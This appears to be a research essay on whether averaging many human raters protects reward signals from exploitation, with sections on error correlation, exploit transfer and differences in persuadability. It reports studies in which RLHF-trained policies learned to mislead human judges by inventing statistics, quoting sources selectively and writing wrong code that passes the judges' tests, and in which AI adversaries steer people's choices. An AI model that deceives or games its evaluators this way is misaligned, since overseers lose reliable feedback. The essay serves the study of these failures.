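Suppose true quality in their simulated set-up has a variance of 1, the same as one rater's error. When one rater picks from 10,000 candidates, only half of the winner's apparent advantage over an average candidate is real. With the pool of 100 raters, about 80% of it is real, and a larger pool with the same overlap does no better. The winner's true quality averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean with one rater, 3.4 with the pool, and 3.9 with a flawless rater. Averaging therefore recovers a little over 60% of the quality lost to rating errors.

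Real reward models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Afrin and Shihab had one reward model choose among 32 answers from each of two small language models, then added three more reward models to the panel. The overstatement of the chosen answer's quality fell by about a third for one language model and by nearly half for the other. The shortfall in quality from the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. They measured quality with another model's scores and tried only one panel of four, so the exact figures may not mean much. But the pattern fits the same researchers' mathematics test, where the clearer benefit of averaging was also a less inflated score for the winner.

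### One error rate, two very different pools

A rater's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater judges correct. Suppose that it is 70%, a figure from an experiment in the next section, and that raters approve 90% of good outputs. This could happen in two ways:

- **Independent errors:** each bad output has a 70% chance of fooling each rater, independently of whether it fools the others.
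- **Identical errors:** 70% of bad outputs fool every rater, and the other 30% fool nobody.

A developer with one rater could not tell these worlds apart, because that rater approves 70% of bad outputs in both.

If 100 raters make independent errors, a bad output receives about 70 approvals and a good one about 90. The highest-scoring of 10,000 bad outputs would receive about 86, so selecting by average approval works well. If the raters all make the same errors, on good outputs as well as bad ones, then 90% of good outputs and 70% of bad ones receive all 100 approvals, and the developer cannot tell which of these are good. The effective number of raters is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

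The pool helps in the first scenario only because the developer compares average approval. If the developer instead accepted whatever most raters approved, the pool would let more bad outputs through, since an output with 70 approvals out of 100 would be accepted. Even with 11 raters, a majority would approve 92% of bad outputs, compared with 70% for a single rater.

Real pools presumably lie somewhere between the two worlds, and ρ does not fully determine where. For example, suppose three raters are each wrong on half of a set of outputs, with no correlation between any two of them. In one case, exactly two raters are wrong on three quarters of the outputs and none is wrong on the rest, so no output fools all three. In another, all three are wrong on a quarter of the outputs and exactly one is wrong on each of the others. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases,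 but only in the second could a policy exploit outputs that fool all three raters.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this general point and shows that it matters for language models. All 67 models in one test failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. A Gaussian model fitted to the correlations between their errors predicted 2.1%, so the whole group failed together about 2.5 times as often as predicted. The result rests on only 17 problems, and failing to solve a problem is different from falling for a trick. Still, it suggests that a calculation based on ρ will tend to understate how often all the raters in a large pool fail together.

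Overlap can also differ between good and bad outputs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve items such as factual claims and computer programs. For openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, though the gap was larger for some pairs. When errors overlap more on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can even become weaker evidence of quality, because the whole committee may have been fooled in the same way. The averages are not evidence that this is typical, but a developer who estimates ρ mostly from good outputs would not notice it.

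### Where the calculation is too optimistic

The search bound assumes that errors have Gaussian-like tails, and the errors behind many exploits don't. Ana, from the first section, overrates one answer in a hundred by six points and makes no other errors, so her error has an average of 0.06 and a variance of only about 0.36. With these numbers and K = 100, the bound on how much the winner is overrated is about 1.9 points, but Ana overrates it by 3.8 points on average. The bound fails here because a rare, large error adds little to the variance, yet a policy with enough attempts will find it.

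When errors are Gaussian and unrelated to quality, the winner's true quality keeps rising with K, though more slowly than its mark. Such errors cannot produce the kind of collapse that Ana's habit caused. A developer who relied on the Gaussian calculation might therefore conclude that extra optimization is wasteful at worst, when it could be harmful.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee that doesn't assume Gaussian-like errors. It requires scores with a fixed range and two separate measures of true quality. The errors in those measures must average zero and be unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the guarantee added nothing to the limits already set by the range of the scale. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful version would need around 100,000 pairs.

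A developer will usually measure ρ on ordinary outputs, but exploitation happens on optimized ones. The bound covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if errors on each new candidate are as well behaved as earlier errors. Afrin and Shihab say that this condition can fail when a policy is trained against its evaluators. Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards outputs that score highly, and after averaging over a large pool, most of the error it can still exploit is shared among raters.

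Broomell and Budescu's model suggests how the overlap could grow. In ordinary answers, length, confidence and citations vary somewhat separately, so raters who rely on different cues often disagree. A policy trained on their average mark gains from supplying all the cues at once, and the raters would agree on those answers. In the numerical example, a rise in ρ from 0.25 to 0.5 would lower the ceiling from four effective raters to two. The number of candidates needed to exploit the pool as much as 10 candidates exploit a single rater would then fall from 10,000 to 100, with no change to the pool. Nobody seems to have measured how much ρ rises for human raters under optimization, so the size of this effect is a guess.

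The last assumption to drop is that errors average zero, which the theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues needs to guarantee an ideal policy. Without it, adding members to the ensemble moves the policy towards their shared bias, at the same guaranteed rate of 1/√n for n members. In a rater pool, the members come from recruitment, screening and training, so hiring more people through the same process brings the average closer to the typical judgment of people hired and trained that way, including their shared blind spots. To change what the average converges to, a developer has to change who gets hired or what raters can check, and the ratings alone won't show whether the change has worked.

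## Do exploits found against some people work on others?

An exploit transfers if a policy finds it by optimizing against some people and it then works on people who took no part. The more exploits transfer, the less a varied pool can help. When an experiment measures an exploit on its original target and on new people, the share of the effect that survives is

T = (result with new people − baseline) / (result with the original target − baseline)

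where the baseline is the result without the exploit. T is 1 if the exploit works equally well on new people and 0 if it does nothing to them.

In tests with misleading answers, rigged games and altered images, exploits developed against people's ratings, or against good models of people's behaviour, mostly worked on new people too, but those developed against other kinds of evaluator often did not. The ideal test would be to train a policy on one group's ratings and then ask both that group and a new one to judge its outputs. Nobody seems to have published this experiment with chatbot raters.

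### Policies that misled new judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained policies on three reward signals, then hired people who had not contributed to any of those signals to judge the results. Two of the policies answered questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. One learned from a reward model based on the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The third policy wrote programs and earned a reward whenever a program passed two simple tests.

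The judges were 35 readers from the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Readers had three minutes per answer, students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody told them whether an output came from a trained policy or from the model before training.

| Task and source of the reward | False positive rate, before and after training | Overall error rate, before and after | Judges whose error rate rose |
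|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 90% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model failed doesn't explain the increase. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Flaws in the reward signals, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably caused these problems.

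We can't calculate T from these results because nobody showed the trained policies' outputs to the people whose ratings produced the reward signals. But an increase of 18 to 24 points among other people is large, and it would be hard to explain if exploits worked only on the original raters.

The Chatbot Arena result suggests that a large, open crowd is not enough protection. The policy trained on that crowd's preferences raised the readers' false positive rate by 23.5 points, close to the 24.1 points for the policy trained on verdicts about similar arguments. However, Wen and colleagues note that feedback of this kind often comes from untrained, anonymous users who might spend a minute on it. Visitors to the site vary a great deal, but probably most of them don't check an answer against a long document, and a policy can exploit everyone who shares that habit.

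The programming result is weaker evidence that exploits transfer to strangers, because Wen and colleagues designed the reward after watching how their own participants tested programs. The participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The reward matches that habit by using two simple tests. It correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

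The policy then learned to write wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, without having seen those tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the program from the model before training passed 58.3%, but the student accepted only the worse program. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on their tests. Carelessness does not explain the result, because students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

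The policies that answered questions learned to invent statistics, quote the passage selectively, and argue consistently for wrong answers. The untrained model had often contradicted itself when defending wrong answers. Readers had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could not check much of this. The time limit probably pushed them towards the same shortcuts.

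The judges were also fairly similar. All the readers were native English speakers with experience of this kind of work, and all the students knew Python. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare judges of different ability. Their experiment therefore shows that exploits transferred to new people, but not whether they would transfer to people chosen for being different.

For ordinary answers, Ouyang and colleagues' test on labelers left out of InstructGPT's training data gives a T of about 0.88, with the 50% accuracy of guessing as the baseline. But the answers compared in that test did not come from a policy's long search for the labelers' weaknesses.

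### How many of the judges were affected

Wen and colleagues compared each judge's error rate on outputs from before and after training to check whether a few unusually gullible judges had produced the average increase. The rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of judges, depending on the reward signal. In statistical tests, the probability of an average increase this large arising by chance was 0.3% for each of the two question-answering policies and 4.9% for the programming policy.

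These percentages overstate what we know about individuals. Even if training had made no difference, about half the judges would have made more errors on the trained policy's outputs. Each person judged a limited number of outputs, and luck would raise the second error rate about as often as it lowered it. Suppose that training really made a share a of judges more error-prone, and that the rest were unaffected or improved. At most half of the rest would show an increase by luck, so the expected share showing an increase is at most a + (1 − a)/2. Rearranging gives

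a ≥ 2 × (share showing an increase) − 1

or at least 42%, 52% and 80% for the three policies. With so few people, especially the ten programmers, these minimums are themselves uncertain.

The true share of readers affected could also be 100%. If the 35 readers split 250 answers from each model evenly, each reader judged only about seven per model. Suppose training raised every reader's true error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%. With so few answers, only about 63% of readers would make more errors on the trained policy's answers, because chance would hide the increase for the rest. The observed 71% is therefore compatible with an equal effect on every reader, and also with a large effect on somewhat less than half of them.

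If half the readers were immune, they could protect a rater pool as Ben does. If everyone were equally vulnerable, averaging their ratings would help only if different wrong answers fooled different people. Wen and colleagues' experiment rules out the most hopeful explanation, that only a few people were fooled. But they do not report whether several people approved the same wrong answers, so we can't tell how much a larger pool would have helped.

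### Steering strangers in a rigged game

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested an exploit on both its original target and new people, though only in a simple game. Players repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face told them whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, an adversary (an AI system trained to influence the players) decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it tried to make players prefer one of them.

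The researchers fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They trained the adversary against this network, which made millions of practice moves feasible, and then tested it on 157 new people. The network chose the adversary's preferred square 76.4% of the time and the new people chose it 70% of the time, compared with a baseline of 50%. T is therefore 20/26.4, or about 0.76.

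Some of the missing quarter may come from errors in the network's imitation of people, and some from differences between the two groups, which the researchers suggest as a possible explanation. If those errors did reduce transfer, direct transfer between groups of people could be higher than 0.76. The size of the original group offered little protection, because the adversary only had to find a strategy that worked on a model of 484 people's typical behaviour, and most of that strategy's effect carried over.

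The adversary worked mainly by hiding rewards. It put a few early rewards on its preferred square, and once a player had settled there, it put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. If a player tended to return to the preferred square after one unrewarded try of the other, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the player had left it.

A strategy that works on people may not work on a different kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. That adversary steered Q-learners to its preferred square 73.4% of the time but steered the network that imitated people there only 58.1% of the time, a T of about 0.35. The adversary trained on the imitation of people steered Q-learners to its preferred square only 55.2% of the time,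 a T of about 0.20. People evidently resemble one another much more than they resemble this algorithm, at least in the ways these adversaries exploited.

In the game with two squares, the adversary could follow each player's choices and adapt to them. A policy usually has no such information about a rater, and neither did the adversary in another of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the adversary controlled only the order of the symbols. After training on a model of 770 people, it raised the average number of errors in 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7 among 139 new people. The exploit transferred, but its effect was modest. The researchers had excluded people who made 32 or more errors from both groups, so the players were more alike than the general public.

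A later competition with the same basic game showed that an exploit can transfer without anyone optimizing it against a model of the players. Researchers submitted methods for assigning the rewards, and the organizers tested them on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded the preferred square in a predictable rhythm, which stopped whenever a player tried the other square. Players chose the preferred square 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. Two slightly different versions, tested on separate groups, had rates of 70.4% and 69.2%.

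Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that this entry induced a stronger preference than any other method in the competition. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, a paper by the competition's organizers, nevertheless concludes that designing rewards with quantitative models was the most successful approach. Neither ranking is very reassuring for a developer worried about exploits, because both approaches worked on new people.

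The effect varied widely between players, so an exploit can transfer well on average while some people escape it almost entirely. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. If they measured it from the 50% baseline, the standard deviation between players was about 17 percentage points. With a bell-shaped distribution, roughly one player in eight would have chosen the preferred square less than half the time. The players least drawn to either square earned more rewards, averaging 28 against 24.6 for the others.

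*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, ICML 2026) looked for a way to identify such people in advance. It analysed the same two-option game and rare-symbol task using very small neural networks, which are easier to interpret. In the two-option game, the adversary mainly changed how people responded to an unrewarded choice and had no significant effect on their response to a reward. About 36% of people resisted it. People's behaviour before the manipulation predicted how strongly they would respond to it, with a correlation of −0.60, and those who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

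If this holds for rating exploits, a developer could recruit people who are hard to manipulate instead of hoping that a varied pool contains some. However, part of the correlation may be an artefact. The reported slope of −0.86 logits per logit suggests that susceptibility was calculated as a change from the baseline. In that case, anyone whose baseline was measured too low by chance would also seem to have changed more, which produces a negative correlation even if baseline behaviour doesn't predict susceptibility. A preference between two squares is also very different from a judgment about whether an answer is true.

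### Images that fool networks and people

Researchers have studied transfer most thoroughly with adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. An image that fools one network often fools others. Testing whether it also fools people is a demanding test of transfer, because the original target isn't human.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten networks at once. They added a layer to each network that blurred the image roughly as the human eye does. The altered images fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the type of image. The researchers then showed the altered images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a flickering pattern, and asked which of two things, such as a cat or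 a dog, was in the picture.

People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same alteration turned upside down, which barely affected the networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. When neither option was correct, people also leaned towards the one the alteration favoured, so it was pushing them towards a particular mistake as well as making the picture harder to see.

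More time did not remove the effect completely. In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two versions of one picture with no time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Even when the picture was of an omelette, people chose the version that the networks rated more cat-like slightly more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points on average. With the smallest alteration, which changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose that version 52% of the time. The output of a network not used to make the images matched the alteration 85.3% of the time. Measured relative to the 50% expected by chance, the effect on people was about 6% of the effect on that network.

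Some of the images worked on several separate groups of participants, though to different degrees. This is the closest these experiments come to testing transfer between people, and it suggests that part of the effect comes from the image rather than the viewer. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the same research, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) takes the results as a reason to worry about AI that manipulates individuals using their online history. The experiments don't test this, because the networks had no information about the viewers. They are closer to a policy that can't tell its raters apart and has to produce something that works on everyone.

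Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by using networks trained to resist small alterations to images. Fooling such a network takes a change that looks more meaningful to people. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With alterations made using the resistant networks, about 90% of responses no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Equally large alterations made using ordinary networks had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

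Gaziv and colleagues used no human data to make the images, so a policy might find exploits that work on people it never learned from. But it isn't clear that the participants were wrong. If nearly everyone sees a bird in an altered picture of a dog, the picture may simply have become a picture of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping their alterations small enough that people without a time limit would generally still recognize the original object. Rating exploits differ because a false statement is still false even if every rater believes it.

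Other researchers dispute how much people and networks have in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement varied greatly between participants and between images. Much of it seemed to come from participants making educated guesses from features such as colour when they had only a few answers to choose from. In experiments that controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

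People agree with one another much more than networks agree with them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) asked 60 participants to choose between two categories for each image. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice with 85–87% accuracy, while four networks trained to resist alterations were 49–51% accurate, about the same as guessing. This may still be consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' findings, because a network might help design an image that misleads people even if it predicts their choices on other images poorly. But experiments that transfer exploits from networks to people probably understate how well exploits would transfer between people.

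### Optimizing against many evaluators at once

Training against a varied pool rewards exploits that work on many raters, and these are likely to work on raters outside it too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found this with image-recognition networks. When they altered images to fool one network, other networks classified 5–39% of them correctly, depending on the pair. When they altered images to fool four networks at once, the fifth classified only 0–6% correctly, even though the alterations were smaller on average.

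The difference was greater when Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to cause a particular mistake, such as calling a dog a bus. Images made against one network almost never caused the same mistake in another, but images made against several often did. This is closer to exploiting human raters, because a policy has to make them mistake a bad output for a good one, not just confuse them.

In a simple model, a larger rater pool lets fewer exploits survive, but those that survive are more likely to work on other people. Suppose that exploits differ in the share s of people they fool, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, and that a policy keeps an exploit only if it fools all m raters in the pool. An exploit that fools a share s of people fools m randomly chosen raters with probability s^m, which averages to 1/(m + 1) over all values of s. An exploit that survives has a probability of (m +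 1)/(m + 2) of fooling one more randomly chosen person.

| Raters in the pool | Exploits that fool all of them | Chance that a surviving exploit fools a new person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 17% | 86% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% |

A larger pool eliminates most exploits, but the few that remain fool nearly everyone. Real training is less strict because it rewards an exploit for its average effect, even if some raters aren't fooled. It also may never find some of the exploits that would survive. The exact percentages depend on the invented distribution of s, but survivors transfer better than exploits in general under any distribution where exploits differ in how many people they fool.

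Optimizing an exploit against many evaluators mainly helps it work on similar ones. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that using ten networks helped their images affect people, but did not establish it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people seldom agreed with the networks, even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label. An exploit that fools a pool of hurried readers might likewise fail against someone who works differently.

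New raters recruited the same way as the pool would therefore be poor at catching the exploits that remain after training. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, ten more students who wrote a few simple tests would probably have approved many of the same wrong programs. A student who routinely tried very large numbers and unusual inputs might have caught many of them, but the others could still have outvoted that student.

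## How much do people differ in what persuades or deceives them?

The adversary in the rigged two-option game steered most new players towards its preferred square, but about 36% of people resisted it. Whether people like that protect a rater pool depends on how they respond. Suppose an exploit adds a points to the ratings of a share s of the pool, costs b points with a share d, and makes no difference to everyone else. Its average effect is

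s × a − d × b

Differences in susceptibility therefore help most when some raters mark answers down for using the exploit, as Ben does with fake citations, rather than ignoring it, as the raters who don't care about bold type do.

Individuals can differ enormously in how they respond to suggestion, but demographic groups respond to most persuasive messages in much the same way, and few people seem to move away from the position a message argues for. A rater is most likely to object to what another rater admires when they know something the other doesn't.

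### Hypnotic suggestibility

Some people respond to suggestions under hypnosis far more than others do. Researchers usually measure this tendency with the Harvard Group Scale, which takes about an hour. A recording guides participants through a hypnotic induction and 12 tasks. It suggests, for example, that their arm is too stiff to bend or that a fly is buzzing around them. Participants then report how they responded.

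Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, combined 15 studies that gave this test to 1,963 people. They left out one task that most studies had reported inconsistently, so scores ran from 0 to 11. About 12% of people scored 0–3, 57% scored 4–7 and 31% scored 8–11.

The results depended heavily on whom the researchers recruited. High scorers made up 17% of participants in one study and 48% in another. On a shorter, five-task version, 42% of 276 surgical patients responded to none of the tasks, compared with 10% of 123 people at a hypnosis meeting. Both groups had an average age of about 52, so age probably doesn't explain the gap. This suggests that developers could make a rater pool more or less susceptible by changing where they recruit, although few recruitment channels will select for susceptibility as strongly as a hypnosis meeting.

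The differences can last for decades. *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (1989) followed 50 people who took a similar hypnotizability test as students around 1960 and again in 1970 and 1985. Their scores correlated at 0.64 over the first ten years, 0.82 over the next fifteen, and 0.71 over the whole period, which means that their scores as students predicted about half of the variation in their scores 25 years later. The median change was one point on a 12-item scale.

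Other studies found less stability over much shorter periods. In *Is hypnotic suggestibility a stable trait?*, scores fell significantly at the second session as participants became disengaged, and people's expectations and subjective experiences explained a sizable part of the variation in their responses. A general fall needn't change people's ranking, but *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* reports a correlation of only 0.44 between a test taken online and one taken in person, so one score predicts less than a fifth of the variation in the other. If a developer screened raters once for resistance to some trick, the results might similarly be a poor guide to how those raters respond under real working conditions.

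Hypnosis scores are probably poor predictors of how someone rates chatbot answers. Psychologists have not isolated a single general trait of suggestibility, so a person who resists one kind of influence may be open to another. Low scorers also fail to respond to suggestions rather than reacting against them.

### Demographic groups mostly respond alike

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested whether some groups respond differently to persuasion. They ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week, they showed some people new campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement, then asked about the candidates.

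On average, the campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across experiments. They moved voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, with a standard deviation of 2. Democrats' opinions moved 0.035 points further than Republicans', but the standard error was as large as the difference, which could easily be due to chance.

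When the researchers broke the effects down by advertisement, party and type of state, they could reject the hypothesis that all the effects on candidates' favourability were equal (p = 0.0002). They couldn't reject it for voting intentions, but that result was closer to significance than the article reported. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects its p-value from 0.96 to 0.0961, along with seven other errors, and reports that none of the corrections changes a conclusion.

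The variation was small in absolute terms but not relative to the average. If the spread of 0.07 points is real and roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of the advertisements moved opinions in the wrong direction. A campaign can ignore differences of this size, but a policy that selects the best-rated of many outputs can benefit from them. However, this variation is between experiments rather than between people, and Coppock, Hill and Vavreck could not rule out sampling error as its cause.

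In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) examined a wider range of messages. They compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative samples with repeats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, for a total of 101,745 responses. For each of 16 subgroups, such as women, graduates or people over 60, they checked whether messages that had strong effects in the original studies also had strong effects in the repeats.

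The repeated experiments produced effects similar to the originals. The slopes relating the original effects to the repeated ones ranged from 0.71 to 1.01, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In 393 comparisons, the two versions differed significantly 59 times and never showed significant effects in opposite directions. But within a single experiment, the subgroups that moved most in the original were mostly not the ones that moved most in the repeat. Some messages were more persuasive than others, and those messages were persuasive for nearly every group.

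These results are discouraging for a developer who hopes to prevent exploitation by balancing a rater pool by age, gender, education and politics. Mechanical Turk workers also do much the same kind of work as raters. But the studies divided people into only two or three categories per characteristic, and the researchers acknowledge that finer distinctions might have revealed more variation.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) draws a stronger conclusion from a series of experiments. He argues that nearly everyone moves at least a little in the direction of the information they receive, and that people rarely or never move the other way. This is encouraging for politics but a problem for averaging ratings. If an argument pushes almost everyone in the same direction, d in the formula above is close to zero, and the pool has no equivalent of Ben.

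The following year, Coppock (2023), in *Conversation Among Critics*, published a discussion of the book by five political scientists. They broadly agreed that backlash is uncommon but questioned how far the rest of the argument reaches:

- John Sides and Eunji Kim pointed out that most real political messages carry group cues, such as which party supports a policy, and the book sets these aside.
- Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other.
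- Jamie Druckman noted that people differ in their ability and motivation to process a message, which the book doesn't explore. He also thought it could not rule out motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they prefer.

Druckman's point about ability and motivation is the most relevant to raters. A fake citation seldom signals a political side, but raters differ in whether they can check it and whether they bother to. A pool with a wide mix of political views could vary very little in that ability or motivation.

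### Similar groups can contain very different people

Most of these experiments cannot show how much individuals differ. The effect of a message on one person is

effect = (person's opinion after the message) − (same person's opinion without it)

In a typical experiment, each person either receives the message or doesn't, so researchers observe only one of the two terms. They can estimate the average effect by comparing two groups, but the same average can come from very different populations:

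| What the message does | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Moves everyone up by 0.05 points | 0.05 |
| Moves 5% up by one point and has no effect on the rest | 0.05 |
| Moves 20% up by one point, moves 15% down by one point, and has no effect on the rest | 0.05 |

A policy trained on the average rating would earn the same reward from all three populations. But in the third, a developer able to identify the 15% could recruit more people like them until the average rating turned negative.

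Comparing subgroups doesn't solve the problem. If the susceptible 5% in the second population come equally from every age group and party, every subgroup will show an effect of 0.05. The message would also spread out opinions in that population, but only slightly. If their standard deviation is normally 1.3 points, it would rise by about 1.4%. Detecting that increase reliably would take about 40,000 people in each group, assuming opinions follow a bell curve and the message's effect doesn't depend on people's starting views.

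A better approach is to test each person many times, both with and without the influence. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) argue that psychologists who want to understand individual minds should explain individual responses rather than draw conclusions about the mind from averages. They also found published cases in which a conclusion about the group described only a small subset of the participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Hypnosis research partly avoids this problem because everyone attempts the same tasks and some people retake the test.

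The effects of persuasion looked much less uniform across people when researchers measured them for each individual. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* describes two experiments that exposed people repeatedly to various influence strategies. In the first, the effects varied widely between people, and the estimated effect of a strategy was negative for many participants. If those estimates are accurate, many people react against influence that works on others, and a rater pool could benefit from including them.

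But the estimated effect of a strategy on one person includes noise as well as that person's real response. Suppose a strategy raises everyone's ratings by exactly 0.2 points, while each rating also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If each person rates ten messages with the strategy and ten without it, about a third of people will appear to react negatively. With a hundred of each, about 8% still will. Researchers therefore have to subtract the variation that noise would produce, or check whether the same people react negatively when tested again. Developers can do this more easily than most survey researchers, because a regular rater may judge thousands of outputs.

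### Do people differ in detecting lies or in trusting?

In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo combined 247 samples of people judging whether strangers were telling the truth, in real time and without special aids. After correcting for measurement error, they found that people's ability to detect lies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The best judges did no better than luck would produce in samples of that size. People differed more in how inclined they were to believe others.

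Differences in trust are easy to mistake for differences in skill. Consider two invented raters:

| Rater | Approves true statements | Approves false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 78% | 70% |
| Sceptical | 50% | 40% |

The sceptical rater has a much lower false positive rate but also rejects half of the true statements. In the standard statistical model of such judgments, the two raters are equally good at telling true statements from false ones. A developer who recruited raters only for their low false positive rates might therefore end up with a pool that is more sceptical but no more perceptive.

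Differences in trust also do little to stop a policy from exploiting the pool. If raters compare two answers, a rater's general trust helps both and mostly cancels out. If they score answers separately, trust shifts all of a rater's scores by a roughly constant amount, which affects the ranking only when different raters judge different answers.

The distinction also matters for interpreting Wen and colleagues' experiment with misleading answers. The policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes raised readers' false positive rate about three times as much as their overall error rate, so it may have made them more willing to approve answers in general as well as less able to tell good answers from bad. The policy trained on verdicts about similar arguments raised the false positive rate only about one and a half times as much as the overall error rate, so readers' reduced ability to tell good answers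 from bad probably explains more of that increase.

Bond and DePaulo's result applies to people who have to judge a stranger mostly by manner and words. Raters with a search engine, a source document or relevant training can do more than guess from tone, so their ability can vary more. The result is most worrying for tasks where raters have nothing to check claims against, because nearly everyone may then be equally bad at them.

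### Who does AI persuade?

Experiments since 2025 have directly tested persuasion by chatbots. The effects are largest when people give the chatbot their attention, which developers pay raters to do.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use a custom chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue subtly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36.

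Part of the reason is that 40% of people in the first group never saw basic income mentioned. When it did come up, the sentences naming it had a median length of only 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Raters are more like the second group, since they have to read the whole output and respond to it. Developers can therefore take little reassurance from the small effect of hidden persuasion in everyday use.

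Velez and colleagues also compared 17 subgroups that they had specified in advance, and most were statistically indistinguishable. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who hadn't moved by 0.021, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). But the average effect was so small that the experiment could reliably detect a gap between these two groups only if it was at least roughly three times that effect.

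The contrast was clearer in the open conversation, which moved people who had supported basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by 0.22. However, the chatbot argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents, so we can't tell whether supporters were easier to persuade or the arguments against the policy were better.

If people differed a lot in which arguments work on them, tailoring should make messages much more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) tested this on the topics of immigration (1,862 people) and schools (1,819 people). GPT-4 wrote either a generic message or one based on the person's traits and beliefs, or held one of two kinds of conversation with them. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Tailoring had no clear advantage, although the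 study could have detected a difference of two points.

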